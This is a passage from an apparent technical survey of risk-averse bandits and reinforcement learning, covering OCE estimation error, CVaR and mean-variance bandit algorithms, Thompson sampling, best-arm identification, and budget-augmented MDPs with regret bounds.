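In practice, the search for a maximum becomes a search for the point where the sample average of $u'(X_i-b)$ crosses 1. This average never decreases as b increases, so the program can find one value of b on each side of the crossing and keep halving the interval between them. If it stops with b within $\eta_1$ of the sample's best value and the average within $\eta_2$ of 1, then for a continuously differentiable utility the extra error in the OCE is at most $\eta_1\eta_2$, or 0.0001 when both tolerances are 0.01.

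For the statistical error, Gupte and colleagues replace the Lipschitz condition with a bound on one variance, $\mathrm{Var}(u'(X-b^*))\le\sigma_1^2$. Concavity and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limit the error to $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}$ times $W_2$, a relative of $W_1$ that averages squared distances. If the reward also has a bounded moment of order above 4, with T bounding the corresponding norm of X, the mean-squared error after n draws is at most

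$$\frac{108\,(\sigma_1^2+1)\,T^2}{\sqrt n}.$$

This covers mean-variance when enough moments are finite, and entropic risk when the reward is sub-Gaussian. Gupte and colleagues need such bounds mainly for gradient-based training. In their survey of earlier work, they mark the results of Ghosh and colleagues as not covering any non-Lipschitz utility, but those results do cover the pure quadratic, which is non-Lipschitz.

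Their rate is also slower. A mean-squared error of order $1/\sqrt n$ means a typical error of order $n^{-1/4}$, so halving that error takes sixteen times as many draws. The slow rate seems to come from the proof rather than the estimator. In the two-action example, $W_2$ is 100 times the square root of the error in the observed disaster frequency, so it shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, but the entropic estimate has a standard deviation of about $99/\sqrt n$ once the sample contains a fair number of disasters.

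The constant is the more serious obstacle for entropic risk. If the reward is normal with standard deviation $s$, the variance of $u'(X-b^*)$ is $e^{\beta^2s^2}-1$, which is about 1.7 at $\beta s=1$ and about 8,100 at $\beta s=3$.

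## Choosing between risky arms in a bandit

In each round of a bandit problem, the agent pulls one of K arms and sees one reward from that arm only. If the rewards count while it learns, as they do for a doctor trying out treatments, it wants small regret. Write $s_k$ for the score of arm k (its CVaR, say), $s^*$ for the best score and $N_k$ for the number of times the agent pulls arm k in n rounds. The regret is

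$$\mathrm{Regret}(n)=\sum_{k}(s^*-s_k)\,\mathbb{E}[N_k].$$

If the pulls only serve to test the arms, the agent has a fixed budget of n pulls and then chooses one arm. The goal is to minimize the probability of choosing the wrong one.

### The best-looking arm

An agent chooses between the safe action from the earlier example, worth 8, and five independent copies of the risky one, which loses 90 one time in a hundred and otherwise pays 10. It pulls each arm 50 times and picks the one with the highest estimated CVaR at level 0.05. With probability 0.605, a risky arm produces no loss in its 50 pulls, and its estimated CVaR is then 10. The probability that this happens for at least one of the five is $1-0.395^5$, or about 99 per cent, so the agent almost always prefers an arm whose true CVaR is $-10$ to one that is worth 8.

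The plug-in bias explains very little of this. The estimate for a single risky arm is on average only 0.35 too high, but the highest of the five estimates averages 9.6, which is 19.6 too high. Taking the highest of five also inflates the ordinary sample mean, but only by 0.98, a twentieth as much.

The chance of a wrong choice falls quickly with more pulls. To keep it below 5 per cent with one copy of the risky arm, the agent needs 299 pulls of that arm, because the disaster is rare. With five copies it needs 457 pulls of each, and with five hundred it needs 914 of each. The number of pulls needed per arm grows only with the logarithm of the number of arms.

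An agent that tries to minimize regret will keep pulling the risky arm if it overrates it, until a disaster corrects the estimate, which takes 100 pulls on average. At a shortfall of 18 per pull, those pulls add 1,800 to its regret. If the agent underrates an arm, it stops pulling it, so the estimate stays uncorrected. Most bandit algorithms therefore add a bonus to each arm's estimate that shrinks as the agent pulls that arm more. The sum is called the arm's upper confidence bound (UCB), and the agent pulls the arm with the highest one. A risk-averse agent can use this bonus even though it favours arms the agent knows little about, because risk aversion concerns the randomness of rewards rather than the agent's ignorance of their distribution.

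### Mean-variance, and the cost of switching

Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, applied this idea to mean-variance. They score the n rewards the agent collects in one run by their average minus $c$ times their variance around that average. (In their notation the agent minimises variance minus $\rho$ times the mean, so $\rho=1/c$.) Their regret is how far this score falls short of the score from pulling the best arm n times. This shortfall is per round, so multiplying it by n makes it comparable with the regret defined above.

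With two arms pulled $T_1$ and $T_2$ times, the variance of the run is

$$\frac{T_1}{n}\sigma_1^2+\frac{T_2}{n}\sigma_2^2+\frac{T_1T_2}{n^2}(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2,$$

where the means and variances are those of the rewards received from each arm. The last term comes from switching between arms with different means. Sani and colleagues call it exploration risk.

Suppose one arm always pays 8 and another pays 20 with probability 5/9 and 2 with probability 4/9. The second has mean 12 and variance 80, so at $c=0.05$ both arms score 8 and are optimal. An agent that alternates between them collects rewards with mean 10 and variance $40+4=44$, so it scores 7.8, less than it would by always playing either one.

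Their first algorithm, MV-LCB, works with rewards between 0 and 1. In terms of rewards, it pulls the arm with the largest value of

$$\hat\mu_k-c\,\hat\sigma_k^2+(1+5c)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N_k}},$$

with $\delta=1/n^2$. The 1 in the bonus covers the error in the mean and the $5c$ covers the error in the variance. An arm with gap $\Delta$ gets a number of pulls of order $\ln n/\Delta^2$ before its bonus is too small to compete. Each of those pulls costs $\Delta$ directly, plus an amount proportional to the squared difference in means, which does not shrink with $\Delta$. For fixed gaps the regret per round is of order $(\ln n)/n$.

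If the gap is zero, however, the algorithm keeps pulling both arms. Sani and colleagues consider two arms with constant but different rewards and an agent that only minimises variance. The variance estimates are always equal, so the bonuses make the agent pull each arm equally often, and the regret stays at $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/4$ however long the algorithm runs. For an agent that maximises the mean, switching between equally good arms does not increase the regret.

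The second algorithm, ExpExp, explores all arms equally for $K(n/14)^{2/3}$ rounds, then commits to the arm with the best estimate. Because it stops switching, its expected regret is at most $2K/n^{1/3}$ for any set of arms. In simulations that used the worst problem from a grid for each $n$, MV-LCB's regret levelled off while ExpExp's kept falling.

The guarantee is weak at ordinary sample sizes. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, ExpExp pulls each arm 80 times. In the two-action example, there is a 45 per cent chance that the risky arm shows no disaster in those 80 pulls, in which case the algorithm commits to it for the remaining 9,840 rounds. In that example's units, the bound allows an expected shortfall of 93 per round, when the rewards span only 100.

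Sani and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can beat the rate $n^{-1/3}$, but a rough calculation suggests that none can. Telling apart two arms whose scores differ by $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ pulls of each. If their means differ by a fixed amount, every pull of the second arm adds a fixed amount to the run's total regret. At $\Delta=n^{-1/3}$, the agent either accepts the regret from $n^{2/3}$ such pulls or risks losing $\Delta$ in every round, and both come to $n^{-1/3}$ per round. When the objective is the ordinary mean, an exploratory pull adds only $\Delta$ to the regret, which leads to the faster rate $n^{-1/2}$. *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure* (2016) later completed the regret analysis for the mean-variance objective.

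### Risk of an arm, of a run and of the total

When risk is measured over a whole run, the best policy may switch arms, even if the agent knows every arm's reward distribution. Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi (2018), in *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria*, illustrate this with two rounds and CVaR at a level below one half, where the run's score is the smaller of the two rewards. After a poor first reward, the second lowers the score only if it is even smaller, so the best second arm can depend on the first reward.

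In long runs this effect fades. The rewards collected come to resemble a mixture of the arms' distributions, and Cassel and colleagues prove that a single arm is asymptotically optimal if the score is continuous and no mixture can beat the best of its components. Every OCE has this second property. For a fixed b, $b+\mathbb{E}[u(X-b)]$ is linear in the distribution of X, and a supremum of linear functions is convex, so for distributions F and G and any p between 0 and 1

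$$\mathrm{OCE}_u\big(pF+(1-p)G\big)\;\le\;p\,\mathrm{OCE}_u(F)+(1-p)\,\mathrm{OCE}_u(G).$$

Dividing a stake between two gambles can still help, because an investor who holds half of each receives the average of the two outcomes, whereas a mixture delivers one outcome or the other in full. For a wide range of other risk measures, however, Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues found in *Risk-sensitive Bandits* that the best policy is a mixture of arms.

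Cassel and colleagues also give a general UCB algorithm, U-UCB, whose regret per round is of order $K^2\ln(Kn)/n$ under smoothness conditions. These conditions are restrictive for some OCEs. For entropic risk, they require $e^{-\beta X}$ to be sub-Gaussian, which is not true even when $X$ is normal.

An agent that maximises the CVaR of its total reward over 1,000 rounds should pull the risky arm every time, although the CVaR of a single pull is far worse for that arm. The safe arm pays exactly 8,000 in total. The risky arm pays 10,000 less 100 per disaster, and in the worst 5 per cent of runs it has about 17 disasters, so the CVaR of its total is about 8,300. Entropic risk and mean-variance rank the two arms the same way for the total as for a single pull, because the score of a sum of n independent pulls of one arm is n times the score of one pull.

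Low variability within a run also does not make the total predictable. Sani and colleagues compare two algorithms on a bandit with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 0 and one that always gives 1. The first algorithm picks an arm at random and stays with it, so its rewards are constant within a run, but its total after n rounds is either 0 or n. The second alternates between the arms and gets the same total in every run, even though its rewards vary from round to round.

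### Confidence bounds for CVaR

Most work on CVaR bandits uses the regret defined at the start of this section, which adds up the shortfalls of the arms pulled. *Exploration vs Exploitation vs Safety* (2014) introduced an early algorithm, MaRaB, which reduced risk but had moderately higher ordinary regret than UCB. The paper left MaRaB's CVaR regret for later work.

Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, describe two ways to build an index. The first, which U-UCB follows, adds a bonus to the estimated CVaR. The second is CVaR-UCB, by Tamkin and colleagues. It starts from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the largest gap between the observed and true cumulative distribution functions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the observed function exceeds the true one nowhere by more than

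$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N_k}}$$

(for $\delta$ up to one half). CVaR-UCB computes the CVaR of the most favourable distribution within this distance, which it constructs by moving a probability of $\epsilon$ from the lowest rewards to the highest possible reward.

After 50 pulls of the risky arm with one disaster, $\epsilon$ is 0.17 at 95 per cent confidence. A bonus based on the same inequality is $\epsilon$ times the reward range divided by $\tau$, which is 346. The first kind of index is therefore $-30+346=316$, even though no reward exceeds 10. CVaR-UCB moves all of the 2 per cent probability observed for disasters to the highest reward, so its index is 10.

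Algorithms of both kinds have regret of order $K\ln n/(\tau^2\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in CVaR. The bonus is proportional to $1/(\tau\sqrt{N_k})$, so it falls below the gap after a number of pulls proportional to $\ln n/(\tau^2\Delta^2)$, each of which adds $\Delta$ to the regret. This dependence on $\tau$ comes from the range of the reward rather than its variance, and it can require a very large number of pulls. The risky arm has a higher CVaR than the safe one only if its disaster probability is below 0.001. To rule out a probability that low when the observed frequency is 0.01, the agent needs $\epsilon$ below 0.009, which takes about $6{,}200\ln n$ pulls if $\delta=1/n$. For $n=10{,}000$ that is 57,000 pulls, more than the whole run.

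Baudry and colleagues prove how many pulls are unavoidable. For any algorithm that does well on every problem in the class, the number of pulls of a worse arm k satisfies

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_k]}{\ln n}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\mathcal K_k},\qquad \mathcal K_k=\inf\{\mathrm{KL}(\nu_k,\nu'):\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(\nu')\ge s^*\}.$$

Here $\nu_k$ is the arm's distribution, $\nu'$ ranges over the distributions considered possible for it, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how fast samples from one distribution rule out another. In the example, the nearest distribution that would make the risky arm as good as the safe one has disaster probability 0.001. The divergence is 0.0141, so the agent needs about $71\ln n$ pulls, or 655 for $n=10{,}000$. A bonus based on the true variance would need roughly $300\ln n$, so most of the excess pulls come from using the range.

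### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling uses randomness instead of a bonus. In each round, the agent draws a plausible distribution for every arm, given the data so far, and pulls the arm whose drawn distribution has the best score. The draws for an arm with few pulls vary widely, so the agent sometimes pulls that arm.

Baudry and colleagues give two versions for CVaR. One of them, M-CVTS, is for arms with a known finite list of possible rewards. It starts with a uniform prior over the probability vectors on that list and updates it by Bayes' rule. In the two-action example, the risky arm's list includes $-90$, so the agent allows for a disaster from the start. After 50 pulls without a disaster, the disaster probability it draws from the posterior is below 0.001 only 5 per cent of the time, so it usually chooses the safe arm, whereas the plug-in estimate always favours the risky one. This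 caution also makes the agent slow to use the risky arm when that arm is good. If it always gave a reward of 10, the agent would take about 4,500 rounds to pull it 50 times.

B-CVTS needs only an upper limit on the reward. It adds one artificial reward at that limit to the observed ones, gives all of them random weights that sum to 1, and computes the CVaR of the weighted sample. Until the first disaster occurs, every reward in the sample is 10, so the agent keeps pulling the risky arm. The upper limit keeps the agent from giving up on a good arm after early bad luck, but it provides no information about losses the agent has not seen.

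As n grows, M-CVTS matches the lower bound to leading order for rewards from a finite list of values, and B-CVTS does so for continuous bounded rewards. According to Baudry and colleagues, they were the first algorithms to do this for CVaR. B-CVTS also had much lower regret in finite runs. On random problems with 30 arms at $\tau=0.05$, average regret between rounds 10,000 and 40,000 rose from 2,150 to 8,493 for U-UCB, from 2,016 to 6,894 for CVaR-UCB, and from 211 to 264 for B-CVTS. U-UCB's regret roughly quadrupled, as did the number of rounds, so it had learned almost nothing useful by then.

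They also simulated a farmer who chooses among four planting dates for maize on poor, sandy soil. Yields are often close to zero and never exceed 10 tonnes per hectare. Day 87 of the year has the highest mean yield, but day 102 has the best CVaR at all three levels tested. The table gives the regret in tonnes per hectare after 10,000 simulated plantings. The last column gives the regret of choosing dates at random, calculated from the CVaRs they report.

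| $\tau$ | U-UCB | CVaR-UCB | B-CVTS | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,128 | 760 | 192 | 3,203 |
| 0.20 | 4,867 | 1,024 | 202 | 6,028 |
| 0.80 | 1,411 | 888 | 287 | 3,695 |

At the most cautious level, U-UCB does barely better than random choice, even though its regret provably grows logarithmically in the long run. A farmer sees one harvest per season, so 10,000 plantings are realistic only in a simulator or across many farms. Baudry and colleagues list slow feedback as an open problem.

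Random weighting works for other scores too. *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (Chang, 2026) extends the optimality result for bounded rewards to any continuous risk measure, including mean-variance and entropic risk. The theorem assumes rewards have a bounded density, which excludes the two-action example and any other arm with a few discrete outcomes.

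Chang states the same result for unbounded rewards, with an algorithm that leaves out the artificial top reward. This result seems to fail for CVaR. After one pull, an arm's weighted sample is always its single reward. If the better arm's first reward is poor, its index stays at that value, while the other arm's index settles near its true score. The chance of returning to the better arm then shrinks exponentially as the agent pulls the other arm, so with positive probability the agent never returns, and its regret grows in proportion to n. This failure would rarely show up in Chang's experiment with normally distributed rewards, because the experiment uses the Sharpe ratio (the mean divided by the standard deviation), which is very high whenever the weights fall almost entirely on one positive reward.

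### Naming the best arm

Ghosh and colleagues apply their concentration bound to the problem of naming the best arm after n pulls. Their algorithm, OCE-SR, adapts a method known as successive rejects. It has $K-1$ phases. At the end of each it drops the arm with the worst estimated OCE, and the survivors share the remaining pulls. By the end of phase j, each surviving arm has had

$$n_j=\left\lceil\frac{n-K}{\overline{\log}K\,(K+1-j)}\right\rceil\quad\text{pulls, where}\quad \overline{\log}K=\frac12+\sum_{i=2}^{K}\frac1i .$$

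With the safe arm, five copies of the risky arm and a budget of 3,000 pulls, the procedure eliminates the first arm after 256 pulls and gives the last two 768 each. Using CVaR at 0.05, it wrongly chooses a risky arm in about 0.3 per cent of runs, compared with 3.2 per cent when every arm gets 500 pulls. With a budget of 300, it only reduces the error rate from the 99 per cent of equal allocation to 98 per cent, because even the last two arms get just 76 pulls each.

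For sub-Gaussian arms and the smooth, strongly concave utilities of the earlier bounds, Ghosh and colleagues bound the probability of naming the wrong arm. With two corrections, the bound is

$$4K(K-1)\exp\left(-\frac{(n-K)\,G}{H\,\overline{\log}K}\right),\qquad H=\max_{i\ge2}\frac{i}{\min\{\Delta_{[i]}/2,\ \Delta_{[i]}^2/4\}},$$

where $\Delta_{[i]}$ is the gap of the i-th best arm. The constant $G$ depends on the utility and the reward distributions. The published theorem takes the largest such constant among the arms, but the proof needs the smallest, because the estimate of every arm has to be reliable. It also contains a factor $1-\alpha$ that does not appear in the proof.

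The error probability falls exponentially with the budget, but more slowly when arms have small gaps. The bound is of no use for deciding how many pulls to make. For mean-variance at $c=0.05$ with the same six arms, it guarantees an error probability below 5 per cent only after about 100 billion pulls, while a direct calculation shows that 5,000 are enough. Ghosh and colleagues tested only the estimators in their simulations and did not run OCE-SR on a bandit problem.

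A related problem fixes the allowed error probability and lets the agent stop once it has enough evidence to meet it. Ahmadipour and Garivier (2025), in *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits*, give an algorithm for this problem with rewards between 0 and 1, using entropic value-at-risk, a risk measure related to entropic risk. The algorithm's expected number of pulls asymptotically matches their lower bound.

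OCE-SR only ranks the estimates, so it can run without knowing $G$. A UCB algorithm needs a bonus in every round, and the confidence interval of Ghosh and colleagues cannot be used to compute this bonus because its constants depend on each arm's unknown optimal b. Substituting the estimated b would make the bonus too small whenever the estimate errs in the wrong direction, and the agent could then permanently stop choosing the best arm.

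If rewards have known limits, the agent can keep b within them and use the worst-case constants for that range, though this widens the interval. For a Lipschitz utility, the Wasserstein bound avoids the problem because it does not involve b.

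## Risk of the total reward: a two-step problem in which the agent must remember

As in the two-round bandit with CVaR, the best action can depend on the rewards already received. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small MDP. In the first state, every action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the second state, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives 1.5 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The objective is the CVaR of the total reward at level 0.25, which is the mean total reward in the worst quarter of runs.

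| After a first reward of 0 | After a first reward of 1 | Total reward (probability) | CVaR, $\tau=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0.5 | Sure 0.5 | 0.5 (1/2), 1.5 (1/2) | 0.5 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0 (1/8), 1 (1/8), 1.5 (3/8), 2.5 (3/8) | 0.5 |
| Sure 0.5 | Gamble | 0.5 (1/2), 1 (1/8), 2.5 (3/8) | 0.5 |
| Gamble | Sure 0.5 | 0 (1/8), 1.5 (7/8) | 0.75 |

A Markovian policy has to act the same way after a 0 as after a 1, so it scores 0.5. An agent that gambles only after a 0 scores 0.75. Gambling after a 0 helps because the sure 0.5 would end half of all runs at 0.5, and those runs would fill the worst quarter, while the gamble lifts three quarters of them to 1.5. After a 1, the sure 0.5 is better because it brings the total to 1.5, while the gamble might leave it at 1.

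Choosing actions at random cannot replace memory here, because mixing does not raise an OCE. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the two actions, the CVaR drops to 0.375.

### Solving the problem with a budget

The agent needs to remember only one number. The CVaR of a total $X$ at level 0.25 is the maximum over $b$ of $b-4\,\mathbb{E}[(b-X)_+]$, so for a fixed $b$ the agent should minimize the expected amount by which $X$ falls below $b$. It can start with a budget of $b=1.5$, subtract the first reward, and remember what is left.

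- After a 0, the budget is still 1.5. The gamble falls short by 1.5 with probability 0.25, an expected shortfall of 0.375. The sure 0.5 falls short by 1. The agent gambles.
- After a 1, the budget is 0.5. The gamble falls short by 0.5 with probability 0.25, an expected shortfall of 0.125. The sure 0.5 leaves no shortfall, so the agent takes it.

The expected shortfall over both cases is $0.5\times0.375=0.1875$, and the score is $1.5-4\times0.1875=0.75$. More generally, the gamble is better whenever the remaining budget exceeds 2/3.

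It remains to find the best starting budget. Repeating the calculation for other values gives the following scores.

| Starting budget b | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

For a fixed policy, the score is concave in $b$, so it has no separate peaks. But here the best policy changes with $b$, and the curve has one peak at $b=0.5$ and a higher one at $b=1.5$. The lower peak is the score of an agent that always takes the sure 0.5. A search that starts near it and only moves uphill would stop there, so an algorithm has to check the whole range of budgets.

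### Why one number is enough for every OCE

Let $R=r_1+\dots+r_H$ be the total reward. The best static OCE is a maximum over policies of a maximum over b, and the order of two maximisations does not matter:

$$\max_\pi\max_b\{b+\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(R-b)]\}=\max_b\Big\{b+\max_\pi\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(R-b)]\Big\}.$$

On the right, the inner problem has a fixed b and asks for the highest expected utility of $R-b$. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in an augmented MDP, whose state is the pair $(s,b)$. Each reward r lowers the budget from b to $b-r$. The augmented MDP pays nothing until the end, and then pays the utility of minus the remaining budget. Since the remaining budget is the starting budget less $R$, this final payment is exactly $u(R-b)$. Its Bellman equation is

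$$V_h(s,b)=\max_a\mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s',b-r)\big],\qquad V_{H+1}(s,b)=u(-b).$$

The augmented problem is an ordinary MDP, so it has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, the budget and the step number. Let $b^*$ maximise $b+V_1(s_1,b)$, and let the agent follow this policy from an initial budget of $b^*$. The OCE of the resulting total reward is a maximum over all $b$, so it is at least $b^*+V_1(s_1,b^*)$. This is the highest OCE any history-dependent policy can reach, so the agent's policy is optimal.

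Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott (2011) proved this for CVaR in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*. They minimised costs and also treated discounted problems without a final step. With discounting, the budget after a reward r becomes $(b-r)/\gamma$, which is the remaining budget in the units of the next step. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), later papers extended their construction to general expected utilities and to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. Wang and colleagues extended it to OCEs. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses an augmented MDP to study sample complexity under static risk measures, and *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) uses one to learn from a fixed dataset.

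With entropic risk, the agent does not need the budget, because past rewards multiply $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta R}]$ by the same factor for every action and so do not change how the actions rank.

### Agents that reassess risk at every step

In the two-step problem, the agent must commit to the optimal plan, which includes gambling after a first reward of 0. If the agent then computed the CVaR of the remaining reward from scratch, it would get 0 for the gamble and 0.5 for the sure amount, and it would abandon the plan. Bäuerle and Ott point out that the agent avoids this conflict if it keeps the budget fixed instead of the risk level. When it still has 1.5 to earn, gambling minimises the expected shortfall, so it follows the plan.

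Many methods from distributional reinforcement learning do reassess risk at each step. They learn the whole distribution of future rewards for each state and action, and the simplest way to make them risk-averse is to pick the action with the best CVaR in every state. On the two-step problem, an agent following this greedy rule always takes the sure 0.5.

The loss can be much larger, even in problems where the best policy needs no memory. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, consider an agent that twice chooses between a sure loss of 5 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and $-10$ otherwise. The objective is CVaR at level 0.1. At the last decision the gamble has a CVaR of $-10$, so the greedy rule takes the loss of 5. Given that choice, the first decision is between $-15$ for the gamble and $-10$ for the sure loss,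 and the rule takes the sure loss again. The agent ends with exactly $-10$. An agent that gambled twice would have a CVaR of 79, because only one run in a hundred ends below 90. (Their table prints 7.9, which seems to be a misplaced decimal point.)

In that example the greedy rule at least maximises the recursive CVaR, but it does not do so in general. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, showed that it can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither the static nor the recursive objective. It can miss the static optimum because it ignores rewards already received, and the recursive optimum because it treats all future rewards as a single total. Lim and Malik added a tracking variable to correct this. The optimal policy is a fixed point of their new rule, but *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency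 of CVaR Optimization* (2024) notes that the rule's behaviour is generally unknown when the current policy is not optimal.

Zhou and colleagues instead learn a separate return distribution for every history. Their method, Trajectory Q-Learning, provably converges to the optimal policy for a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. Wang and colleagues object that it essentially ignores the Markov structure and is therefore inefficient. With 20 steps and rewards of 0 or 1, for instance, there are over a million possible reward sequences but only 21 possible totals.

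More recent distributional methods put a running total in the state. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls this total the "stock" and searches a grid for its best starting value. The paper proves that the result comes within any chosen margin of the best static CVaR. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) does something similar for spectral risk measures. An inner search finds a policy, and an outer search covers the parameters of the risk measure. Their algorithm has convergence guarantees and outperformed earlier distributional methods in their experiments.

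### Learning the transition probabilities

So far the agent has known the MDP. When it does not, Wang and colleagues run an optimistic learning algorithm in the augmented MDP. They scale rewards so that every total lies between 0 and 1. In the tabular version, which keeps a separate entry for every state and action, the reward distributions are known and the agent has to learn only the transition probabilities. Each episode has four steps:

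1. The agent estimates the transition probabilities from its visit counts.
2. It works backwards from the last step and computes a value for every state and budget. To the value of each action it adds a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has taken action a in state s.
3. It chooses the starting budget $\hat b_k$ that maximises $b+\hat V_k(s_1,b)$, where $\hat V_k$ is the optimistic value from step 2.
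4. It plays the episode and subtracts each reward from the budget.

The budget makes the state space larger but adds nothing to learn, because the agent knows exactly how a reward changes the budget. One visit to a state improves the estimates for all budgets.

The regret bound follows from two short comparisons. With the bonus, $\hat V_k$ is very likely to be at least the true optimal value $V^*$ for every budget. Together with the choice of $\hat b_k$ this gives

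$$\mathrm{OCE}^*=b^*+V^*(s_1,b^*)\;\le\; b^*+\hat V_k(s_1,b^*)\;\le\;\hat b_k+\hat V_k(s_1,\hat b_k).$$

The policy $\pi_k$ that the agent plays has an OCE of at least $\hat b_k+V^{\pi_k}(s_1,\hat b_k)$. The shortfall in episode k is therefore at most $\hat V_k(s_1,\hat b_k)-V^{\pi_k}(s_1,\hat b_k)$, the amount by which the algorithm overestimates its own policy. Analyses of ordinary reinforcement learning already bound the sum of these amounts, and only the scale of the final payment is different. Up to logarithmic factors and terms that grow more slowly with K, the result is

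$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)\;\lesssim\;V_u\sqrt{SAHK},\qquad V_u=\max_{|t|\le1}|u(t)|.$$

The factor $V_u$ is 1 for the mean, $1/\tau$ for CVaR, $1+c$ for mean-variance and $(e^\beta-1)/\beta$ for entropic risk. (The bonus has to include this factor too. The published pseudocode omits it, which makes the bonus too small for utilities with values well above 1.)

These formulas assume totals between 0 and 1, so c and $\beta$ must be rescaled along with the rewards. In the two-action example from the first section, rewards span 100 units. With the settings used there, $V_u$ is 6 for mean-variance, 20 for CVaR and about 2,200 for entropic risk. The bound guarantees the same average regret as for the mean only after $V_u^2$ times as many episodes, which is 36 times as many for mean-variance, 400 times for CVaR and nearly five million times for entropic risk.

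A computer also cannot store a value for every real-valued budget. The usual solution is to round rewards up to a grid with spacing $\eta$, which keeps the budget on the grid too. Rounding changes the total reward by at most $H\eta$, and its OCE by at most the same amount, so $K$ episodes add at most $KH\eta$ to the regret. With $\eta = 1/K$, as Wang and colleagues suggest, the added regret is at most $H$.

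### Sharper bounds for CVaR

The factor $1/\tau$ is too pessimistic for CVaR, as it was when estimating a single CVaR from samples. Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022) gave the first regret bound for CVaR in an MDP in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. Instead of adding a bonus, they change the estimated model by moving some probability from every observed transition to an imaginary state that gives the highest reward forever. They move more where data are scarce. Their bound covers any objective that is a suitably smooth weighted average of the quantiles of the total reward. It grows like $S^{3/2}$ in the number of states, and they expected a more careful analysis could reduce this.

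Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, did so and also proved a lower bound. For any $\tau$ below one half and any algorithm, there is an MDP on which the expected regret is at least

$$\frac{1}{24e}\sqrt{\frac{S(A-1)K}{\tau}},$$

once K is large enough. The proof starts from two arms that pay 0 or 1. One pays 1 with probability $1-\tau$, the other with probability $1-\tau+\varepsilon$. Their CVaRs are 0 and $\varepsilon/\tau$, so the gap is $\Delta=\varepsilon/\tau$. Telling the arms apart takes about $\tau/\varepsilon^2$ pulls, which equals $1/(\tau\Delta^2)$. For the mean, a gap of $\Delta$ takes only about $1/\Delta^2$ pulls. To turn this into an MDP, they use a tree in which the agent's actions lead to one of many final states and only the last step pays a reward. Each pair of a final state and an action then works like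 one arm of a very large bandit.

Their algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, follows the same four steps as the general one and can use either of two bonuses. The simpler bonus depends only on the range of the shortfall and gives regret of order $\tau^{-1}\sqrt{SAHK}$. The other uses the estimated variance of the next state's value and improves the bound in two ways.

The range-based bonus allows for the full variation of the shortfall at each of the H steps, but the variances at these steps add up to no more than the variance of the shortfall at the end of the episode, which is at most 1. Accounting for this removes the factor $\sqrt H$ from the regret bound. If b is close to the $\tau$-quantile of the total, the variance of the shortfall is also of order $\tau$ rather than 1, as with independent samples, which reduces the factor $1/\tau$ in the bound to $1/\sqrt\tau$. With $H=20$ and $\tau=0.05$, the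 two changes together reduce the main term of the bound by a factor of 20.

The second improvement requires the estimated b to be close to the quantile, and quantiles can be hard to estimate. For example, the median of a large sample of fair coin tosses is about equally likely to be heads or tails. Wang, Kallus and Sun therefore assumed that the total reward of every policy has a density above some positive minimum. This assumption excludes all problems with discrete rewards, including the two-step problem. They left open whether it was necessary. Their bandit algorithm, whose regret is of order $\sqrt{AK/\tau}$, needed no such condition.

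Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, proved that the assumption is unnecessary. The argument does not look for the quantile at all. Because rewards are never negative, a starting budget of 0 has no shortfall and scores 0. The budget $\hat b$ that the algorithm selects must score at least as well, so

$$\hat b-\frac{1}{\tau}\,(\text{estimated expected shortfall})\;\ge\;0.$$

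Since $\hat b$ is at most 1, the estimated expected shortfall is at most $\tau$. The shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed its mean, which is at most $\tau$ plus the estimation error. The same algorithm with the same variance-based bonus therefore also has the better rate for discrete rewards.

| Method | Main term of the regret | Condition on the total reward |
|---|---|---|
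| Imaginary best state | $\tau^{-1}\sqrt{S^3AHK}$ | highest total must be attainable |
| Range-based bonus | $\tau^{-1}\sqrt{SAHK}$ | none |
| Variance-based bonus, 2023 | $\tau^{-1}\sqrt{SAK}$ | none |
| Variance-based bonus, 2023 | $\sqrt{SAK/\tau}$ | density above a positive minimum |
| Variance-based bonus, 2026 | $\sqrt{SAK/\tau}$ | none |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | $\sqrt{SAK/\tau}$ | |

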